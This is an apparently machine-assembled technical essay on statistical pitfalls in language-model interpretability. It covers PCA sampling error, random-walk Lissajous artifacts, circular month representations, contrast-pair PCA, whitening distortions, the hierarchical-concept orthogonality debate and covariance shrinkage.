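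Cross-validated PCA uses a second measurement instead of a noise model. Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues used it in 2019 on recordings from the visual cortex of mice that saw each image twice. The method finds components from the responses to the first showing, then projects the responses from both showings onto each component and averages the products of the paired values. Noise that differs between showings averages out, leaving the variance caused by the images.

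This procedure fails when applied directly to a neural network, because a second run on the same text gives the same activations as the first. The method then returns the ordinary eigenvalues, sampling error included. Paraphrases can act as repeats, but the method then measures which variance is preserved when the wording changes, and still doesn't show how much the components depend on the choice of texts.

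To test whether a component is a real direction, a researcher can find the components on half of the texts and compute the variance along them on the other half. With ℓ = 9 and 128 samples in each half, the first component has an observed variance of 45 on the data that produced it. On the other half the variance is about 1.8, compared with 1 for pure noise. The standard error under pure noise is about 0.125, so the direction is clearly real, and 1.8, unlike 45, reflects how much of it the component captured. This estimate does not require isotropic noise, but the two halves must not share documents or templates.

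Reconstruction error can mislead even on held-out data. Projecting a new activation onto more components always reduces the error, because the projection uses the same coordinates it has to reconstruct. The error has a useful minimum only if the researcher hides some coordinates of the new activation and predicts them from the rest.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can produce misleading shapes even when the sample covariance is accurate, if the observations have an order, such as time or position, and nearby observations resemble each other. If the similarity between two observations depends only on the distance between them, the principal components are approximately sine and cosine waves, whatever the observations represent. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives this connection between components and Fourier modes for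 physical systems whose statistics are the same at every site.

A random walk gives the same result. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, consider a walk in which each position is the previous one plus an independent random step. In many more dimensions than there are steps, all the steps are nearly orthogonal and about equally long. The inner product of two positions then depends only on how many steps they share, so the randomness drops out of the calculation. For a long walk of n steps, the position at step t along component k is proportional to

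cos(πkt/n)

and component k explains a share of the variance equal to

6/(π²k²)

For a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance and the second another 15%. The walk moves steadily from one end of the first component to the other, even though its steps are random, and goes out and back along the second. Plotting the two components against each other gives a parabola, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. This is the arc or horseshoe seen in many fields. Other pairs of components produce loops called Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match to these curves. The steps need not be isotropic or Gaussian, as long as their covariance is finite and has a rank much larger than the number of steps.

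Recording the walk for longer doesn't remove the pattern. A commenter on the blog post *the purposeful drunkard* notes that the first component still tends to explain at least 61% of the variance when the steps outnumber the dimensions. A single walk is in effect one sample, however many points it contains. The commenter suggests that PCA behaves as people expect only when given several independent walks.

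A pull towards a fixed point weakens the pattern. In Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein's version, each step first multiplies the current position by 1 − α. The walk is free when α is near zero, and the positions are independent when α = 1. For values in between, a high-dimensional walk moves outwards to a certain distance, then wanders around a sphere. It almost never returns to the centre, so a plot of its distance from the centre could suggest that it had settled into a stable state.

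Researchers who study training have seen these curves when they save a network's weights at intervals and run PCA on the saved copies. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* describes a 2016 paper whose author found oscillations and Lissajous curves in such plots and could not easily explain them. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein examined the image classifier ResNet-50 and a linear model, the variances of the principal components resembled those of a random walk with drift. Both models were learning, so the curve would look much the same with or without learning, and a match with a random walk does not rule learning out.

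In neuroscience, Shinn described the problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023). Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, summarise two ways in which these oscillations arise. Signals can be smooth in time or space, or they can be copies of one brief signal with different delays. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* shows how delays do this. If neuron i responds as aᵢz(t + τᵢ), with a small delay τᵢ, its response is approximately

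aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t)

When neurons share one signal, z, but carry it at different delays, PCA also finds a component shaped like its derivative, z′. Larger delays add components shaped like higher derivatives. A researcher could mistake these components for separate stages of a computation.

In a well-known case, Menozzi, Piazza and Cavalli-Sforza mapped principal components of human gene frequencies across continents, and researchers read the gradients as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008 Novembre and Stephens showed that similar gradients and waves arise whenever genetic similarity declines with distance, even without any particular migration. In *An illustrative introduction to the domain dependence of spatial principal component patterns*, Lehr and Hohenbrink (2025) explain a related problem in hydrology and say that their field has paid it little attention.

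### Circles and trajectories in language models

False arcs should be expected in plots of activations across layers, because a token's activation moves through the residual stream in steps, like a walk. *The purposeful drunkard* warns against the common reading that one component develops with depth while another peaks in the middle layers and then returns to baseline, since a random walk produces both patterns. A suitable null would replace each layer's output with a random vector of the same length, add up these vectors and repeat the PCA.

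The turning points of an arc can still be meaningful. Another commenter on the post argues that in a process with stages, the second component of PCA tends to turn near the midpoint of development, which may differ from the midpoint in time. An independent measurement, such as a change in the model's errors at the same point, could confirm this. A third commenter proposes testing significance by shuffling the data, but this would not help much. Shuffling destroys the dependence between neighbouring steps, so even a random walk would appear to have significant structure.

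In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each in order around a circle. They grouped similar features from a sparse autoencoder, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and ran PCA on the result. The circles usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first tracked intensity.

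Noise is unlikely to explain the order. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, counting rotations and reflections as the same. A random arrangement would be correct once in 360 times, or about once in 90 if a researcher could choose the best of four planes. For twelve months, there are almost 20 million arrangements.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether each plane was a single two-dimensional feature. One index measures how much information the plane's two axes share at the rotation where they share least, which would be zero if the plane combined two independent features. Another measures the largest fraction of points that fit in a narrow band, which would be high if the plane combined features that are active at different times. They averaged each group's scores over the planes of neighbouring components, up to the fourth and fifth, and compared the groups. The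 three circles were among the top candidates. But the researchers had already picked them out by eye, and smooth periodic data would also score well, so these tests cannot rule out smoothness as the cause of the circles.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that smoothness is indeed the cause. In ordinary text, how often two months appear together depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that simple word embeddings trained on such statistics must place the months on waves, with the longest wave forming the circle. If co-occurrence decays exponentially over a distance σ, with the year scaled to length 2, the variance of wave n is proportional to

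1/(1 + σ²π²n²)

When σ is large, this falls as 1/n², the same rate as in a random walk. For sequences with two ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts Lissajous curves instead of circles, and these appeared in the embeddings too.

These shapes are not sampling errors. The twelve months are the whole population of months, and a circle that follows from the statistics of language would survive any increase in data. Smoothness instead casts doubt on how to interpret the shapes. A circle shows that a model represents nearby months as similar, but the model may have no mechanism that uses the circle as a whole. The same applies to maps and timelines. Karkada and colleagues show that a linear probe can read a year from a few of these waves, so the probe can succeed even if the model does not store the year as a number.

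The theory also held up when Karkada and colleagues tested it by removing all sentences in which two months appear together. The circle persisted in embeddings of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words that vary with the season and link the months indirectly.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, tested the prediction with shuffled labels. They computed month embeddings from 17 million tokens of Wikipedia and rotated the predicted circles to fit them. The average cosine between prediction and embedding was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled. The shuffled value is above zero because the rotation can partly fit any arrangement. This comparison rules out an accidental match with the calendar. It does not rule out smoothness as an explanation, and should not, because the theory assumes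 smoothness.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported that language models place stars and other celestial objects on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and found spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere, in five of seven models. The three lowest harmonics look like a sphere when plotted alone, but they are only part of the pattern, which continues in groups of five and seven components with finer detail. Storan and colleagues also found a weaker version of the pattern in word statistics from four astronomy books with 131,000 tokens in total, so it can arise without a large language model.

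Unlike PCA, interventions can provide evidence that a model uses a direction in its computation. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered calendar arithmetic questions, and concluded that the models use the circles to compute their answers. Smooth word statistics can explain why a circle exists, but not why changing it would change the answer.

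### PCA on contrast pairs

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, often uses PCA to find the direction of a concept such as honesty. The estimate is the first principal component of the activation differences within contrast pairs.

If every difference between paired activations runs from dishonest to honest, the concept contributes the same vector, δ, to all of them. PCA software normally subtracts the mean first, which removes δ completely. The first component then shows only how the pairs differ from one another. A common solution is to reverse the sign of every other difference. This brings the mean close to zero, so δ appears as extra variance.

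With reversed signs, the spiked model applies directly. If the differences also contain noise of variance 1 in every direction, the variance along δ is

ℓ = 1 + ‖δ‖²

For 256 pairs at width 4,096, PCA can detect δ only if its length exceeds 2. At a squared length of 8, ℓ is 9 and the cosine is 0.5, as before. Averaging the original differences would give a cosine of 0.58, and it has no minimum length for detection. At a squared length of 4, averaging still gives 0.45, while PCA cannot detect δ. PCA does worse because it doesn't use the researcher's knowledge of which prompt in each pair is the honest one.

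Real differences also vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the pairs cover several subjects and the effect of the concept depends on the subject, which adds a direction with variance 30. The first component will then follow the subject, since 30 is more than 9, and collecting more pairs will only make it follow the subject more precisely. Projecting new pairs onto the component, with their original signs, would reveal this mistake, because nearly all the differences have the same sign along the concept direction, but only about half do along the subject direction.

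A component can give most new pairs the same sign and still be an inaccurate estimate of the concept's direction. In the example with isotropic noise, the component with a cosine of 0.5 would give 92% of new pairs the same sign, so a researcher could report 92% accuracy for a direction 60 degrees away from the concept.

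## Does whitening reveal geometry or create it?

PCA depends mainly on the largest eigenvalues of the sample covariance, S. Whitening divides the activations' component along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue, so the smallest eigenvalues, which have the largest relative errors, affect the result most. Researchers whiten anyway because a few strong directions dominate the distances and angles between raw activations and hide any pattern in the weaker ones. A pattern that appears only after whitening may come from either the network or the whitening itself.

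### Dividing by the worst-estimated eigenvalues

If n is greater than d, the whitened samples have a covariance of exactly the identity, however inaccurate S is. The errors show up only in new activations, whose covariance after whitening is

S^(−1/2) C S^(−1/2)

where C is the population covariance. If C is the identity, this expression equals S⁻¹, and a direction with a sample eigenvalue of λ has a variance of 1/λ in new data instead of 1. With 8,192 samples at width 4,096, the smallest eigenvalue is about 0.086. Whitening stretches that direction by a factor of 3.4 and gives it a variance of almost 12, although the population varies there exactly as much as anywhere else. Averaged over all directions, the held-out variance is 1/(1 − γ) = 2.

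| Independent samples (n) at width 4,096 | γ | Average held-out variance | Range across directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 409,600 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.83 to 1.23 |
| 40,960 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.58 to 2.14 |
| 8,192 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.34 to 11.7 |
| 5,120 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.28 to 90 |

For Gaussian data, the table applies to any invertible population covariance C, however steep its spectrum. S behaves like C^(1/2) W C^(1/2), where W is the sample covariance for an identity population, so C cancels and the expression above has the same eigenvalues as W⁻¹. Koltchinskii and Lounici's bound does not help here, because whitening needs the same relative accuracy in every direction, including those with the least variance.

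These errors can be mistaken for real structure in the activations. If a researcher computes the whitening map from 8,192 activations, applies it to a much larger new set and runs PCA on the result, the first component will have a variance of almost 12. It will be the direction whose variance the original sample underestimated most. The split-half check for principal components also detects this problem. When the map is computed on one half of the documents, variances on the other half should all be close to 1. Adding a constant to the eigenvalues before inverting them limits the errors but whitens the data less completely.

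### Samples that are all equally far apart

With no more samples than dimensions, software usually inverts only the nonzero eigenvalues of S, and the outcome no longer depends on what the samples represent. To see why, put the centred samples in the rows of a matrix X and write its singular value decomposition as X = U D Vᵀ. The whitened samples are then the rows of

Z = √(n − 1) U Vᵀ

The matrix D, which recorded how much the samples differ along each direction, has cancelled. The inner products between whitened samples are the entries of (n − 1) U Uᵀ. Unless the samples happen to be degenerate, U has n − 1 columns, and these span everything orthogonal to the vector of ones, which centring removes. Therefore U Uᵀ = I − 11ᵀ/n, where 1 is the vector of ones, and every pair of samples has the same squared distance:

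‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² = 2(n − 1)

After whitening 500 activations, every pair is √998 ≈ 31.6 apart and has a cosine of −1/499. Two paraphrases of one sentence end up as far apart as a recipe and a legal contract. The points form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. When the same map is applied to new activations from a population with identity covariance at width 4,096, their average variance in the 499 remaining directions is only 1/(γ − 1) ≈ 0.14, where γ is the width divided by the number of samples. The original 500 activations have a variance of 1 in those directions.

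Averages of these whitened samples also follow fixed rules. If a researcher sorts the samples into groups of equal size, the group averages form another regular simplex, even if the groups are random. If group B is part of a larger group A, the averages satisfy

m_A · (m_B − m_A) = 0

exactly. The researcher could call the groups "mammals" and "animals" or draw both from a hat, and the difference between the smaller group's average and the larger group's would still be perpendicular to the larger group's average.

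The distortion begins well before n falls to d. Consider a pair of related samples among many unrelated ones, and let ρ be the cosine that the pair would have after whitening with the true covariance. Whitening with a covariance estimated from all the samples, including the pair, changes it to about

ρ(1 − γ) / (1 − γρ²)

At width 4,096, a true cosine of 0.8 becomes 0.77 with 40,960 samples, 0.59 with 8,192 and 0.33 with 5,120.

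### Are hierarchical concepts orthogonal?

Simplices and perpendicular differences are the geometry that Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported for concepts such as animal, mammal and bird. They studied the output vocabulary instead of activations. A language model stores an output vector u_y, or unembedding, for each token y, and computes the probability of the next token from its inner product with the final activation h(x):

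P(y | x) ∝ exp(h(x)ᵀ u_y)

Any invertible linear map applied to the output vectors leaves all these probabilities unchanged, provided that the activations undergo the opposite map. The model's predictions therefore don't determine the angles between output vectors, and a researcher has to choose coordinates. Park and colleagues want coordinates in which concepts that can vary independently, such as the sex of a person and the language of the text, have orthogonal directions. They estimate them by whitening:

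g_y = Cov(u)^(−1/2) (u_y − ū)

Their argument for orthogonality starts from what a concept vector should do. Adding the animal vector to an activation should make animal words more likely, but should not change the odds of "bird" words against "mammal" words. If such vectors exist, with each word's projection depending only on whether it belongs to the concept, it follows that

ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal and ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal

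The vectors for mammal, bird, reptile and fish should also be the corners of a simplex.

The tests used Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, with 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Each concept had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. Each concept's estimated vector lies along Cov(g_w)⁻¹ E(g_w), where g_w is the whitened vector of a word w in the concept.

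This procedure uses two covariances, only one of which is estimated from few samples. The whitening step computes its covariance over Gemma-2B's entire vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, at a width of 2,048. The vocabulary is the whole population, so this covariance has no sampling error. The covariance within a concept can come from as few as 35 training words in the same 2,048 dimensions, and Park and colleagues estimate it with shrinkage. When the shrinkage is strong, the estimated vector is close to the plain average of the concept's word vectors.

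### The case that it happens everywhere

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these results provide no evidence about language models. The paper expands an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They ran the original code on material where the geometry should not appear, including emotion words grouped under categories such as joy, sadness and anger, and five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". They also replaced the trained output matrix with a random one. In each case the plots resembled those for animals.

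A proof supports the experiments for models whose width is at least as large as their vocabulary. In such models, whitening can make all the output vectors orthogonal, so any made-up hierarchy will satisfy the theorem. The proof's example has six tokens, of which a, b and c are "bleggs" and only a is a "lant". The example mistakenly defines the blegg vector as the sum a + b + c, which gives an inner product with lant − blegg of 1 − 3 = −2, not 0. Using the average, as the original definition of a concept vector's length requires, gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. With that correction, the proof is the same as the rule for nested groups from the case with no more samples than dimensions.

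Gemma-2B is far from that case, because it has 125 tokens for every dimension. With γ = 0.008, the formula for a related pair turns a cosine of 0.8 into 0.798, so whitening hardly changes the similarity of two particular words. It does fix an average. Over all pairs of tokens in the vocabulary,

average of (gᵢ · gⱼ)² = d

whatever the model has learned. If the vectors have similar lengths, their cosines have a typical size of 1/√d, just as for random vectors. Individual pairs can still be much more similar than that.

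For actual models, Golechha and colleagues therefore rely on the fact that random directions in high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. The cosine between two such directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 0.022 at width 2,048. Even the largest of the 175,528 cosines among 593 random directions would typically be about 0.1. Whitening matters because random vectors with a steep spectrum are less orthogonal. If the jth eigenvalue were proportional to 1/j at this width, the typical cosine would be about 0.16 before whitening, seven times as large as after it.

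This makes orthogonality weak evidence in whitened coordinates. As Golechha and colleagues point out, two directions are more orthogonal than chance only if their cosine is clearly smaller than 1/√d. Noise in an estimated direction also tends to make related concepts look orthogonal. But a cosine well above 0.022 is informative, because chance rarely produces one.

Yet the near-orthogonality of random vectors cannot explain the parent–child result. If the vectors for animal and mammal were unrelated, their inner product would be close to zero. The inner product of ℓ_animal with ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal would then be close to −‖ℓ_animal‖², which is not zero. For plain averages of random vectors, with a words in the parent and b in the child, the expected cosine is

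−√(b / (a + b))

or −0.45 when the parent has four times as many words. A cosine of zero requires the child's vector to contain the parent's vector in full, which random vectors do not do by default.

### Shared words

The random output matrix still gave a cosine near zero because parent and child share words. Every mammal word is also an animal word, so both averages include it. Suppose the whitened vectors are random with squared length d, and that the parent has a words and the child has b. The parent's average then has an expected squared length of d/a. Its expected inner product with the child's average is also d/a, because each of the b shared words contributes d/(ab). Subtracting the first quantity from the second gives zero, so the difference between child and parent is perpendicular to the parent on average, for any width and any vocabulary size.

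Kiho Park replied to the critics that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and that a new version added them. One baseline gave each child a random parent, and the cosines moved away from zero. Park takes this as evidence that high dimension alone doesn't produce the orthogonality, and it is. But random vectors would also give a nonzero cosine with this baseline, so this doesn't show that meaning is responsible for the orthogonality.

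Another baseline shuffled the output vectors among the words. A child concept might then consist of "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and its parent of the same three words plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". Orthogonality remained after the shuffling, as the calculation above predicts. Park then chose the training words separately for each concept, so that the parent's set no longer contained the child's. This removed the orthogonality for the shuffled vectors but not for the original ones.

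This is the best evidence in the exchange, although the split removes only part of the overlap. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) say they chose 70% of the words independently for each concept, so on average 70% of a child's training words are also among its parent's. For random vectors and a parent four times as large as the child, the split moves the expected cosine only from 0 to −0.16. Using separate words for parent and child would move it to −0.45 and give a sharper test.

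Testing on held-out words also shows why nonsense categories look real in plots. Suppose we average 100 words' random vectors at width 2,048 and score each word by its projection onto that average, scaled so that full membership is 1. The 100 words in the average score 1 ± 0.22, and all other words score 0 ± 0.22. A plot would show a well-separated category, though its words have nothing in common. A word from the same nonsense category that was left out of the average would score about 0.

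Park and colleagues ran this check on the noun concepts. They fitted each concept's vector to 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. For most concepts, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. After shuffling, the held-out words also scored close to 0. So the vectors for most real concepts generalise to new words, unlike vectors for nonsense categories.

Both sides' published plots are poor evidence. A commenter on the critics' post notes that mammal words must appear on the positive side of both axes because they helped define both. The commenter also found that the original code seems to remove the vertical axis's component along the animal vector before drawing it, which would make the axes perpendicular by construction.

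The emotion words are weaker evidence for the critics than they first appear. Golechha and colleagues expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions, but their plot showed joy words clustered around zero on the sadness axis. Park objected that the plot never used a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, Park computed a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, about ten times the typical value for random directions. The positive sign is unsurprising, since both are emotions and people use the words in similar contexts. Sadness and the difference sadness − joy were far from orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.68, but the cosine would be about 0.71 even if joy and sadness were orthogonal and equal in length.

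The critics are right about simplices. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, so four category vectors in 2,048 dimensions almost always form one. A random vector also falls outside the shape formed by the others unless the number of categories is astronomically large. Park replies that the theory makes a stronger prediction, which is that each category's words gather at its corner, but concedes that the words are slightly dispersed in practice. Testing that prediction also requires held-out words.

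Park and colleagues also report an intervention. They added the vector for a parent contrast, such as plant against animal, to the final activation and found that the odds between words in a child contrast hardly changed. This might look like independent causal evidence, but the change in log-odds between two words is always

ℓᵀ(g_y₁ − g_y₀)

whatever the text. The experiment therefore measures the same inner products again. It would add more if the vector were added at an earlier layer, where the rest of the network could respond to it.

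### Hierarchy from word counts

Nava and Wyart tested for hierarchy in a way that avoids shared words, because each concept contributes the vector of a single word. They started from text statistics. In English Wikipedia, two words occur near each other more often the closer they are in the WordNet hierarchy. The excess over chance falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them:

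f(distance) = α e^(−β × distance)

For a balanced tree of concepts, they prove that this decay fixes the order of the leading principal components. The first component has the same value for all concepts at one level. The next separates the main branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones separate finer branches, such as birds from fish. The result applies to simple word embeddings, which depend only on such counts.

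They then sampled trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each root concept, and compared the principal components with the prediction. If U_k and V_k contain the first k observed and predicted components, the agreement is

‖U_kᵀ V_k‖² / k

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This equals 1 for a perfect match and on average k/15 for a random subspace. Both the word embeddings and Gemma-2B's output vectors matched the prediction substantially better than the same vectors with shuffled labels. The match was similar with and without whitening, so whitening did not create this structure.

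The result depends on the data used to compute the whitening map. Nava and Wyart used the full vocabulary. If they had used only the 15 vectors in each tree, whitening would have made all the words equally far apart and erased the hierarchy.

They also repeated the parent–child test. In Gemma-2B and in artificial embeddings built only from the fitted decay, the difference between child and parent was nearly orthogonal to the parent, while random parents gave cosines well away from zero. The comparison with random parents is weak for the same reason as before, since random vectors that share words would show a similar gap. But the artificial embeddings show that word counts can produce the pattern without a mechanism for handling hierarchies. Even without noise, the difference and the parent are not exactly orthogonal in these embeddings, which also counts against exact orthogonality as a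 design principle of the model. Karkada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the circle of months.

These results partly support both sides. Gemma-2B's output vectors reflect the hierarchy of concepts, and chance does not explain this. But near-orthogonality and simplices are poor evidence for it, and the hierarchy may reflect the statistics of text more than how the model computes.

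Whitening can matter more for other methods. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes autoencoders that learn broad features, with narrower ones beneath them, from output vectors. The features had a coherent meaning only when the vectors were whitened. This is likely because an autoencoder normally minimises squared error, so without whitening it uses most of its capacity on the directions with the greatest variance. The result is evidence that whitening can make real structure easier to find, although the features were judged by reading lists of words, not by a score.

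A later paper, *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), takes the criticism into account. It measures 28 contrasts between languages, such as English against French, in three models. Most pairs of contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal after whitening. The researchers acknowledge that high dimension can cause this, so they interpret the exceptions instead, which tend to involve related languages. This is a better use of whitened cosines, but shared words may be a problem here too. The contrasts come from single tokens, and related languages spell many words identically, so two contrasts can contain the same output vector.

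### True eigenvectors against random ones

If whitening finds meaningful coordinates, the eigenvectors of the covariance should matter as well as the eigenvalues. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tested this by transferring concept directions from one language to another. The standard method finds the rotation that best aligns the two sets of vectors. They compared it with a version that whitens the vectors first, using the covariance of the output vocabulary, and with a fake version that uses

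Σ_fake = V Λ Vᵀ

where Λ contains the true eigenvalues and V is a random rotation. The fake map stretches and shrinks by the same amounts as the real one, but along meaningless directions.

Across 17 models and four language pairs, real whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and fake whitening in 51.0%, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.95). Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from damping the strong directions, not from the meaning of the eigenvectors. But a win rate near 50% is what chance would produce, so there was hardly any benefit to explain. The result shows that the true eigenvectors don't help with this task, though they might still matter in one where whitening improves the result.

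They also added 0.1 to every eigenvalue before inverting. In a model where most eigenvalues are much smaller than 0.1, the real and fake maps would both do little more than rescale the vectors, so the test could not distinguish them.

Acharya and colleagues used the same eigenvectors to reach their main claim, that concepts lie in directions where the output vocabulary varies little. For 27 concepts based on word pairs, they computed the difference of means in each model's final activations and measured how its squared length is distributed over the eigenvectors. They plotted the cumulative share of squared length against the cumulative share of variance, starting with the strongest eigenvector. The score is the signed area between this curve and the diagonal, and a negative score means that the concept lies disproportionately in low-variance directions. The score averaged −0.282 and was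 negative for all 17 models.

But a random direction's curve also falls below the diagonal, because the direction spreads its length evenly over the eigenvectors while the variance is concentrated in the first few. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/j at width 4,096, a random direction would score about −0.39. In the actual models, random directions scored between −0.16 and −0.28. In 13 of the 17 models, concepts lay more along weak directions than random directions did. The exceptions were both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE. The average gap between concepts and random directions was −0.082, so roughly 70% of the original effect was a property of the spectrum.

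The remaining effect is real in most of these models, but the supporting experiments are weaker than their p-values suggest. Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with sparse autoencoder features and linear probes, because subtracting two averages could remove strong shared directions. These scores ranged from −0.167 to −0.276, all within the range for random directions. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probes scored −0.185 and random directions −0.175. The reported p-value below 10⁻¹⁵ comes from comparing the scores with zero, but scores for random directions would also differ significantly from zero.

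For differences between the output vectors of paired words, they used a more suitable baseline of 1,000 random token pairs from the same vocabulary. In the four models tested, the random pairs scored between −0.07 and −0.12, and the concept pairs scored between +0.05 and +0.10. Differences within concept pairs therefore lie more along strong directions than random differences do. Whitening shrinks those directions, so whitening the vocabulary weakens the concept differences relative to other differences between words.

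The variance that whitening removes also reflects how much each direction affects the model's output. When the final activation moves by a unit vector v, the resulting changes in token scores have variance vᵀ Cov(u) v across the vocabulary, so steps along strong directions alter the output more. Acharya and colleagues found something similar when they added parts of concept vectors at four earlier layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the part along the strongest tenth of the eigenvectors raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 383%, compared with 223% for the part along the weakest tenth. In four of the five models, the strongest part raised perplexity significantly more at one or more of the strengths tested, after the researchers excluded settings that wrecked the model's predictions altogether, using a rule they chose after seeing the results.

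## How much can shrinkage repair?

Whitening goes wrong mainly because the smallest eigenvalues of the sample covariance, S, are too small. Shrinkage raises them, and lowers the largest ones, by pulling S towards a simpler matrix. The inverse of the resulting matrix can be usable with far fewer samples than the inverse of S would need. How well shrinkage works depends on the true spectrum, and the steep spectra of real activations are a hard case.

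### One weight for every eigenvalue

The standard method comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. They mix S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

C_w = (1 − w) S + w m I

Linear shrinkage replaces each sample eigenvalue λ with (1 − w)λ + wm, where m is the average eigenvalue and w is a weight between 0 and 1. It leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

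To find the best weight, define the error of an estimate as the sum of the squared errors of its entries, divided by the width d. S is correct on average, so the cross term between its random error and the error of the target vanishes. The expected error of the mixture is then

w²a² + (1 − w)²b²

where a² is the variance of the true eigenvalues around m, and b² is the expected error of S. The minimum is at

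w = b² / (a² + b²)

and the error there is a²b² / (a² + b²). For Gaussian data, b² is approximately γm².

Suppose half of the true eigenvalues are 0.5 and the other half are 1.5, and there are 8,192 samples at width 4,096. Then m = 1, a² = 0.25, γ = 0.5 and b² ≈ 0.5. The best weight on the identity is 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, and the error falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. Using only the identity scaled by the average eigenvalue of S would reduce the error to 0.25, which is three quarters of the improvement.

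| | Range of eigenvalues | Variance of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Sample covariance | 0.06 to 3.54 | 0.75 |
| After linear shrinkage | 0.69 to 1.85 | 0.08 |

The shrunk eigenvalues vary less than the true ones. Ledoit and Wolf explain that they should, because the sample eigenvectors are inaccurate. Each sample eigenvector mixes directions with different true variances, so the true variances along the sample eigenvectors are less spread out than the true eigenvalues.

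Shrinkage can make individual estimates worse. Burda and Jarosz trace the idea to the James–Stein estimator of a mean, which lowers the total error over all components but not necessarily the error of each one. In the example, suppose a researcher chose a direction in advance and its true variance is 1.5. The sample covariance estimates this variance to within about 1.6%, while the shrunk covariance gives about 1.17, which is 22% too low. The raw estimate is therefore better for finding the variance along one known direction.

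In practice, the weight must be estimated from the data. Ledoit and Wolf estimate b² from how much the products xᵢxᵢᵀ of single centred activations differ from S, and a² + b² from the variance of the sample eigenvalues. In *Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation*, Chen, Wiesel and colleagues (2009) derive a weight that provably does better on Gaussian data. Their second version did better still in simulations, especially when n was much smaller than d. Activations are often far from Gaussian, so this advantage may not carry over.

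### A separate correction for each eigenvalue

Linear shrinkage moves all eigenvalues by the same rule, but nonlinear shrinkage can correct each one separately. *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model* (Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone, 2013) derives the best corrections when γ is at most 1 and the population has a few directions that stand out, with variance 1 in all others. Every sample eigenvalue inside the noise bulk should become 1. The best value for an eigenvalue above the bulk depends on how the researcher measures error.

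When γ = 1 and one direction has a true variance of 5, its sample eigenvalue is 6.25. The sample component lies 30 degrees from the true direction, so the squared cosine between them is 0.75. The best replacements for 6.25 are as follows.

| What should be accurate | Best value |
|---|---|
| Covariance, by its largest error along any direction | 5 |
| Covariance, by squared error | 4 |
| Covariance, by the sum of the absolute eigenvalues of the error | 3 |
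| Whitening map, by squared error | 2.9 |
| Inverse covariance, by squared error | 2.5 |

The values differ because three quarters of the sample component's squared length lies along the strong direction and one quarter lies in the noise. For the covariance, the right value is the average of the variances, 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1 = 4. For the inverse, the average of their reciprocals is 0.75/5 + 0.25/1 = 0.4, which gives a value of 1/0.4 = 2.5. For a whitening map, averaging the reciprocals of the standard deviations and converting the result back to a variance gives 2.9. If the aim is for new activations to have variance 1 along the component after whitening, the right value is 4, the true variance along it. A researcher who shrinks a covariance for one purpose and then inverts it for another is therefore using the wrong correction, though any of these values is better for the inverse than 6.25.

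Real activations do not have a flat bulk. For a general population and γ below 1, Ledoit and Péché showed in 2011 that the best value by squared error is

λ / |1 − γ + γλ g(λ)|²

where g is the function from the general Marchenko–Pastur equation, evaluated just below the real axis. This equals the true variance along the sample eigenvector. If the population is the identity, the formula returns 1 for every eigenvalue. Using it requires an estimate of g. *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) obtains one by first estimating the population eigenvalues, and extends the method to cases with more dimensions than samples.

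The split-half check for principal components estimates the same quantity without a formula, and averaging over several splits reduces the noise.

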